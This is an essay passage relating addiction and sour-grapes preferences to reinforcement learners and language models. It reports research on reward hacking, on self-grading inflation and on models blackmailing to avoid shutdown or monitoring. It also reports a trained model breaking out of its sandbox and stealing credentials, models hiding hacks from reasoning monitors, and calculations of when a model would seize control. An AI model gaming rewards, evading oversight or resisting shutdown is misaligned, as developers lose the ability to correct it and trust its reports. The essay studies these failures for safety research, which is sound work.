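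Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, argues that an agent should score the state of the world rather than its own observations. The agent first learns a model of the world, then uses it to infer the world's state. In Hibbard's example, three switches go on and off in a nearly regular pattern. The agent can see two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the state of the third. It could use a delusion box to replace what it sees of the first two, but the box would not affect the third. The pattern has a 1% chance of breaking at each step, so an agent that stops watching makes worse and worse guesses. Hibbard proves that this agent never uses the box.

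The proof covers one small example and relies on the world being slightly unpredictable. In a perfectly regular world, the agent could learn the pattern and stop watching without losing anything. The designer also has to describe what matters in a way that matches something in the model the agent eventually learns, which is harder for human health than for a switch.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) makes the argument with a personal example. Hibbard predicts that becoming a methamphetamine addict would end his concern for his health and his wife. He cares about both now, so he doesn't take the drug. Turner gives a similar reason why the robot leaves its button alone. The reasoning has the same weakness as serving Bob's initial wants, which is that it protects bad goals as well as good ones. It also protects only an agent that foresees the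 change, and someone who takes opioids for a bad back hasn't chosen to become an addict. People's values also shift when they try things, whereas Hibbard's artificial agents have a fixed way of scoring the world.

### A snake with two kinds of food

Behzadan and colleagues made an early attempt to produce addiction in an actual learning program. They used the game Snake, in which a constantly moving snake grows whenever it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. Their version had an 8×8 grid and a snake that began four cells long. A healthy seed gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one cell longer. A "drug" gave k times as much reward but lengthened the snake by u cells, which made the rest of the game harder.

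They trained agents 20 times in each of three versions. In the first, the drug had no effect. In the second, it gave 1.5 times the reward of a seed and added four cells, and in the third, it gave six times the reward and added eight. The agents scored best in the first version. In the other two, their scores were lower and levelled off early.

Behzadan and colleagues call behaviour addictive if it pursues short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. A lower score doesn't show this, because the game is harder when the snake grows by eight cells at a time. What the agents ate is better evidence, but still weak. In both versions with a working drug, they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. The amounts were also similar in the two versions, though the drug was worth 30 in one and 120 in the other. An agent that headed for the nearest food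 would behave in much the same way. The researchers suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre routine that more exploration would have fixed.

There is also a mistake in the arithmetic. The researchers derived a condition that would guarantee addiction, which is that the immediate gain from the drug outweighs everything the snake could earn later by staying short:

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

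Here γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. They say they chose k = 6 to meet this condition, but with γ = 0.9, the left side is 5/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 64 − 4 = 60, so k would have to be above 55. A second condition requires u to be larger than k, so a single drug would make the snake at least 59 cells long on a grid of 64 cells. The first condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents could still become addicted at k = 6, but the theory doesn't predict that they will.

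The drug in this game is also just a large reward with a delayed penalty. It produces no surge like the one in Redish's model, which learning cannot cancel. An agent that took too much of it would be more like Heyman's day-by-day chooser than like someone whose learning signal a drug has distorted.

### Satisfied without solving the task

A natural safeguard is to limit how much reward a shortcut can give. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether this works when the reward comes from relieving needs that build up, like hunger.

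In the main task, an agent in a small grid world has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward for success is between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. To help it learn, the agent also has three needs: to see new things, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little every step, up to 1. The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent gets a reward equal to the fall in D, or a penalty equal to the rise.

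These rewards can't add up to more than 0.75, whatever the agent does. Over T steps the total is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

because every drive in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. If the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.5, up to 0.6 and then down to 0, the rewards are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.75. The final drive can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the drive at the start. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds when later rewards count for less.

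In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a shortcut, an action that resets all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earns the agent the full reward of 0.75. Taking it again later only recovers the reward the agent has lost since then as its needs grew.

An agent that gives up on the task can therefore never earn more than 0.75, with or without the shortcut. To check whether solving the task earns more, Metoyer found the shortest solution to each of 200 random layouts. These solutions took between 9 and 26 steps, and with one or two presses of the reset added, they earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The best plan in these layouts is to press the reset once or twice and still reach the goal.

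The agents did not do this. Metoyer trained them with a standard algorithm in four settings, which differed in how fast the needs grew and whether the algorithm rescaled its learning signal within each batch. The agents learnt to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, which involves fetching a ball from a locked room, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it. The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone and all 20 succeeded when Metoyer added the needs, but only 1 did when the agent could also reset them.

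The agents' behaviour doesn't look much like addiction. They chose almost at random among their seven actions. An agent choosing completely at random would press the reset on 14% of steps, and these agents pressed it on 6% to 27%, depending on the setting. They pressed it less often than chance where their needs grew slowly. They usually picked up the key but rarely opened the door. On the test layouts, their needs stayed low and they earned about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned.

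Pressing the reset also did not displace a learned tendency to seek the goal. All but one of the 80 runs reached the goal at least once, typically very early in training, but few of the runs that failed had ever partly learnt to reach it. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode and so collects nearly all the available relief by accident. These frequent small rewards may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

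A small penalty for each press solved the problem. The table gives results for 20 runs at each penalty size, in the setting where needs grew slowly and the algorithm rescaled its learning signal.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical episode length (steps) | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 635 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 627 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 35 | 1.0% |
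| 1 | 20 | 22 | 0.0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 per press would rescue only about 3 runs in 20. A rough calculation suggests it rescued more because 91 random presses lose 9.1 in penalties, far more than the 0.75 they can gain, so acting at random now loses reward overall. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents cut back to about 27 presses an episode, which lost them only 0.27 and left most of the relief.

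The agents could also settle on a losing routine without any reset. When needs grew quickly, many of them kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, they lost between 1.3 and 1.5 points of satisfaction per episode this way. Solving the task would have earned them more reward, so they hadn't found a clever way to get it. In the second task, agents did this for a while, and then almost all of them stopped.

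Metoyer used one algorithm with nearly fixed settings on two small tasks, and encouraging either more or less random behaviour might have changed the result. But the experiment shows that limiting a shortcut's reward isn't enough to stop a learner from settling on it. Ring and Orseau's planner would have solved Metoyer's task because solving it earns more reward, but a real learner can miss the better plan when the shortcut is easy to find by chance.

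### When an option disappears

All these agents could take a shortcut to reward. An artificial learner can also lose an option, as the would-be pilot did, and one might expect it to develop sour grapes.

Behzadan's snakes used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. After taking an action, the learner updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

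The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available to the learner in the next situation. In the simplest version, which stores the estimates in a table, nothing else changes.

Suppose a learner sets out for lunch every day and then picks a place to eat. From experience, it values the café at 10, the bakery at 6 and the canteen at 3. With γ = 0.9, setting out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Then the café closes and disappears from the list of actions. The bakery is now the best option, so setting out is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With α = 0.5, the learner adjusts its value for setting out as follows.

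| Day | Error on setting out | Value of setting out afterwards | Value of the café | Value of the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 0 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | −3.6 | 7.2 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 6.3 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | −0.9 | 5.85 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | −0.01 | 5.4 | 10 | 6 |

The error, a kind of disappointment, almost disappears within ten days. The value the learner assigns to the café hasn't changed, because it updates only the values of actions it takes. If the café reopens after ten years, the learner will go straight back. In Elster's account, frustration fades because the desire fades. The learner's disappointment fades because it expects less from lunch, even though its ranking of the options stays the same. People might work the same way. The patients with permanent colostomies could have become happier by expecting less of each day without caring any less about their old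 lives.

Devaluation therefore doesn't follow from the algorithm, but other features of a learner could produce it, such as shared weights. Most modern systems compute every estimate from the same network rather than storing each one in a table, so an update to one estimate can change others. Turner gives the example of an agent that already runs away from wolves. If a bear then frightens it, it may learn to run from large furry animals in general.

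In the lunch example, suppose the learner values the café at 10 by adding a shared weight of 4 for places that sell pastries to a weight of 6 for the café itself. It values the bakery at 6 by adding the same shared 4 to a weight of 2 for the bakery. After the café closes, the bakery gets worse and its lunches are worth only 4. The learner corrects its estimate by lowering both of the bakery's weights by 1, to 3 and 1. The café's value is now 3 + 6 = 9, although nobody has eaten there since it closed. If the bakery had improved, the café's value would have gone up. So a shared network can lower an agent's estimate of an option it has lost, but the change depends on how similar options turn out, not on the lost option being out of reach.

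Early bad luck can have a larger effect. Suppose the café closes but stays on the learner's list, and the learner walks there, finds the door locked and gets nothing. The café's value falls from 10 to 5, below the bakery's 6, and the learner starts eating at the bakery. As with the broken coffee machine, a single number can't show that the café was good but shut. If the learner only ever tries the highest-valued option, it will never find out that the café has reopened.

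How long this lasts depends on exploration. A learner that picks one of the three places at random on a tenth of days will try the café about once a month. One good lunch there raises the café's value from 5 to 7.5, and the learner goes back to it. Programmers often reduce exploration as training goes on, and then a mistake may never be corrected. Ring and Orseau describe an idealised agent that stops exploring altogether. Its only goal is to preserve its own program, which the world briefly deletes whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is sure enough of the pattern, it never takes that action again, even if the action has become harmless. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a 2026 study of simplified learners, similarly finds that what an agent learns can depend on the strategies it tries first.

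A learner that stops trying a door because it was locked resembles the would-be pilot who never applies because she wrongly believes the job would bore her. It differs from a person with adaptive preferences in Elster's sense, whose old preference returns as soon as the option is available again.

Elster's mechanism also requires frustration to be unpleasant, so that weakening the desire brings relief. Frustration isn't unpleasant for the learner in the lunch example, because an error changes its estimates but doesn't count as a punishment. Metoyer's agents fit the mechanism better, because unmet needs reduce their reward and the reset removes a need without meeting it. But the need soon grows back, and the key was always within reach. A proper test for sour grapes would make the key unavailable for part of the training, then return it and compare how readily agents with and without the reset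 pick it up again.

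## What flawed training does to the goals of language models

The learners described so far could do little outside their small worlds. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can write code, send emails and run other software, so a shortcut it learns in one task could affect many others. Developers first train the model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks that a grader scores. Graders make mistakes. If the grader only checks whether a program passes its tests, the model can get full marks by ending the program before the tests run.

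Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model that does this on coding tests may have learnt only a habit for those tests, or it may have acquired the goal of getting high scores whenever its work is graded, by whatever means work.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to do single-digit arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarise news stories in a sentence. In one version of the training, a model graded its own answers from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward, so it could earn more reward just by grading itself higher. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended only on the true score.

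A short proof shows why a reward-maximiser would inflate its grades. If honest work earns 0.6 on average and a top grade earns 1, each honest answer earns an average of 0.4 less than an inflated one. The reward-maximiser gains nothing later by being honest now, because the top grade is always available.

When the Llama model's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05. A model with outside grading had a true score of about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded true scores by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation occurred without an incentive. Some of it may not be overconfidence, because the true score depends on how many words a summary shares with a reference text, and a good summary can share few.

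The training rewarded only writing a high number, and the models learnt to do that. Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models would seek reward another way if nobody asked them for a grade, so a habit of writing high numbers explains the result as well as a goal of getting reward does.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play small grid games in text form. Each game has a reward that the model sees and a hidden score for what the designers want. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarding tile and earned about 9 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track as intended and earned 24. Like Metoyer's agents that kept dropping and picking up a key, GPT-5-mini had settled on a shortcut that was a poor way to earn even the visible reward.

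In another game, a tile could switch the same Qwen model off, and the model got top marks for not resisting. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. Like Tom with his closed bridge, it acted on a false belief, so its behaviour revealed little about its preferences.

Those models had no training on the games. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on them, the visible reward rose but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding routine early, and they settled on it before discovering the safer one. Encouraging them to explore didn't solve the problem. This shows that flawed rewards can entrench a routine within a game, but not that the routine affects anything outside it.

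### Cheating that spreads

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a wider effect in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks they knew the models could cheat on. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learnt to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid's team tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

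Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with a Llama model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would usually fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then put the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked at a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it.

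Misconduct rose as the models learnt to cheat, but not in runs where they never learnt to. Other models were told during training that cheating counted as "aligned behavior in this case". They cheated too, but in the other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated.

Two models can earn the same reward for the same acts and end up with different dispositions. Researchers at Anthropic offer one possible reason. They compare a language model to an actor that can play many characters from the text it learnt to predict, including the helpful assistant. Rewarding forbidden cheating in training may strengthen a dishonest character, who would also lie and sabotage. Rewarding permitted cheating needn't do so, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar.

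Permission doesn't always help. Golechha, Black and Bloom also repeated Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute and found no measurable benefit from permission, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model a favourable view of cheating before it learnt to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents which said that reward hacking helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. But after it learnt to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents, with misconduct scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model's stated opinion therefore predicted poorly how later training would change it.

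### A model that pursues its score

The best evidence that flawed training can give a model a new goal comes from *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). They trained a large Claude model, which they named Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its sealed-off computer, stole passwords, and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

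Hacker-Opus passes William James's obstacle test. When something stood between it and a high score, it used whatever was available to get around the obstacle. Its written reasoning also focused strongly on satisfying the grader.

But when there was no clear grader, or when misconduct would not earn more reward, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, or sought reward beyond the current task. Hacker-Opus would be like the man on opioids if he did almost anything for the drug when he was on his dealer's street, but went home to his children on other days.

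*RL creates split personas*, an essay without new experiments, argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever character is likely to earn reward in each context. If so, a model can have several sets of goals, each limited to certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for misconduct can confine it to particular contexts instead of removing it. A developer who tests the model outside those contexts could then wrongly conclude that the misconduct is gone, like a man with an addiction who moves two hundred miles away, feels no urge for a year and thinks he is cured.

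*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also tests for reward-seeking, by varying what a model believes about its grader. If a model seeks reward, a copy that believes graders like short answers should write shorter answers than a copy that believes they like long ones. The test depends on how firmly the model holds these beliefs, and Jose and Stastny's results suggest that trained-in beliefs can be shallower than they look.

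### Hiding a shortcut without giving it up

A developer who notices a model discussing shortcuts may want to penalise it for doing so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when Google did this by accident in a small training run, where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any released model.

Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, according to the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

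If the run began with 100 hacks and the number grew by the same 26%, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Nearly all of the apparent improvement would have been in what the model wrote. In a comparable run whose grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept discussing its hacks about as much as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence.

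This case is like that of the would-be pilot who still longs to fly but has learnt to keep quiet about it. The model may not have been hiding anything deliberately, because training could have made it less likely to use certain words. The result still explains why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, a policy that Dragan and Popa (2026) set out in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

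Written reasoning may be losing its value as evidence. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to directly monitor what happens inside a model.

### Advice that changed the adviser

If the effects of flawed training can spread beyond its tasks, the effects of good training might too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for good training whose effects would spread this way. Earlier tests had put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

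Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test brought its blackmail rate on the test close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Similarly, the rats that learnt to stop pressing a lever in one chamber started again in another.

Kutasov and colleagues instead trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, where the user had to make the hard choice and the model only had to reason about it well. The model's own misconduct in the fictional tests still fell to about zero, and it did better on a separate audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut misconduct by more than a factor of three.

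The change carried over from giving advice to resisting temptation, which makes it more like a new goal than a new habit. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Hacker-Opus also looked aligned in ordinary audits, and a model may behave well in a fictional dilemma because it recognises a test. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Advice on dilemmas could be an unusually effective kind of training and still leave gaps that the audits missed.

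### Trained contentment

Developers can also train a model to approve of the role they have given it. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and aims for Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any rules itself. It acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because Claude was trained on it, but still wants to know where Claude disagrees.

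Training pushes Claude towards agreement, so we should expect it to agree whether or not the role is a good one. Disagreement would go against that push, so it is reasonable to treat it as more informative, though flawed training could produce disagreement too.

A language model trained to approve of its role resembles Friedman's obedient wife, whose upbringing taught her what to approve of. If the model has approved of its role since its character first took shape, its approval is not an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because the model has not given up anything it previously wanted. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately instil contentment in their subjects, but an AI developer can at least try to instil it in a model and measure the results.

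Philosophers disagree about whether it would be wrong to create willing servants whose interests mattered morally. Steve Petersen defends creating them. He argues that if a robot really wants to do laundry, doing laundry is good for it, and nobody has overridden an earlier wish. People don't choose their first wants either, since they get them from evolution and their parents.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that a being with the moral status of a person should have a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. They think it would be wrong to design one that cheerfully sacrificed itself for our convenience. Adam Bales argues that designing such beings to serve us would violate their autonomy, even if they served willingly.

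Petersen is right that the servant has no earlier self whose wants were changed, so the usual complaint against adaptation doesn't apply. But evolution doesn't benefit from our contentment, whereas the designer of a willing servant benefits from its wants and also made it approve of them. We therefore can't rely on its approval to tell us that the arrangement is fair. The freedom to explore that Schwitzgebel and Garza propose would help, because we would have better reason to believe a servant that had tried other ways of living and still chose service.

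### Satisfying cheap wants

Developers could satisfy an unintended want instead of training it away. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends this for wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a model's desire for a high score. It compares them to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but does little harm in people who have enough to eat. Most people would steal, though, if they had no other way to get food.

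In the essay, developers choose the reward with a version of the lottery test used to value a holiday in Bangkok. They look for a reward that the model values as much as a gamble with a 99% chance of its favorite outcome among those they can easily provide and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They then give the model this reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and perhaps add a small bonus for good work.

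Suppose the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers will keep their promise. It should try to seize control only if its chance of success is above 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. If it had expected to get only 40% of what it wanted by cooperating, any chance above 40% would have been enough.

This reverses sour grapes, because the options change to fit the wants. It is also more like paying cocaine users for clean tests than curing them, since the want remains and could matter again if the payments stopped. Redwood Research sees a further danger in models with more ambitious aims. If 90% of a model's unintended motivation is for high scores and 10% is for power, satisfying the desire for high scores leaves mostly the desire for power.

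The developers would also have to find out what the model wants. In the essay's test of the procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. A summary of its reasoning suggested that it regarded such wants as undesirable, so its denials may be no more reliable than approval it was trained to give. Repeated choices with real consequences would be better evidence, as they are for people.

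### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Each dose can make the man on opioids more tolerant or sensitised, and his craving may grow while he abstains. A language model differs because developers usually fix its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before they release it. After that, neither using the model nor leaving it idle can change how attached it is to reward. Hacker-Opus should be as ready to steal an answer key after a million harmless conversations as after none. It can still respond to what it reads within a conversation, and developers can retrain it.

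Fixed weights also make it safer to satisfy a model's easily met wants. Giving the man opioids may strengthen his addiction. In Redwood Research's example, by contrast, developers calculate how a reward would change the weights but never apply that change to the model in use, so the reward reinforces nothing in that model.

The training itself also differs from the models of addiction. In Redish's model, a drug raises a stored value estimate without limit, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that methods without such estimates dominate the training of language models. One common method compares several answers to the same question. If one answer scores 1 by cheating and three others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the method in its simplest version strengthens the cheating answer with a learning signal of 0.75. Once all four answers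 cheat, each scores the average, and the shortcut stops producing a learning signal, as coffee did for the newcomer to the café.

Nobody has shown that language models have anything like pleasure or withdrawal. They often appear to express emotions, such as frustration with a hard task, but they learnt from text written by people who have emotions. Elster's mechanism and the relief account of addiction both depend on distress, so neither can be applied to language models without further evidence. Incentive sensitisation fits Hacker-Opus somewhat better, because it allows for a strong, cue-triggered pull without pleasure. But it describes changes in dopamine systems, and Hacker-Opus resembles people with addictions only in its behaviour.

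A trainer also chooses a model's tasks and rewards, and can try to choose what it will approve of afterwards. No dealer or ruler has that much influence over a person. The influence is imperfect, since most reward hacking begins with an accidental flaw in a grader. But it lets researchers keep a copy of the model from before the flawed training and give both versions the same choices, as Qi and colleagues did. That comparison is impossible with people, so the man on opioids can only try to remember what he wanted before he hurt his back.
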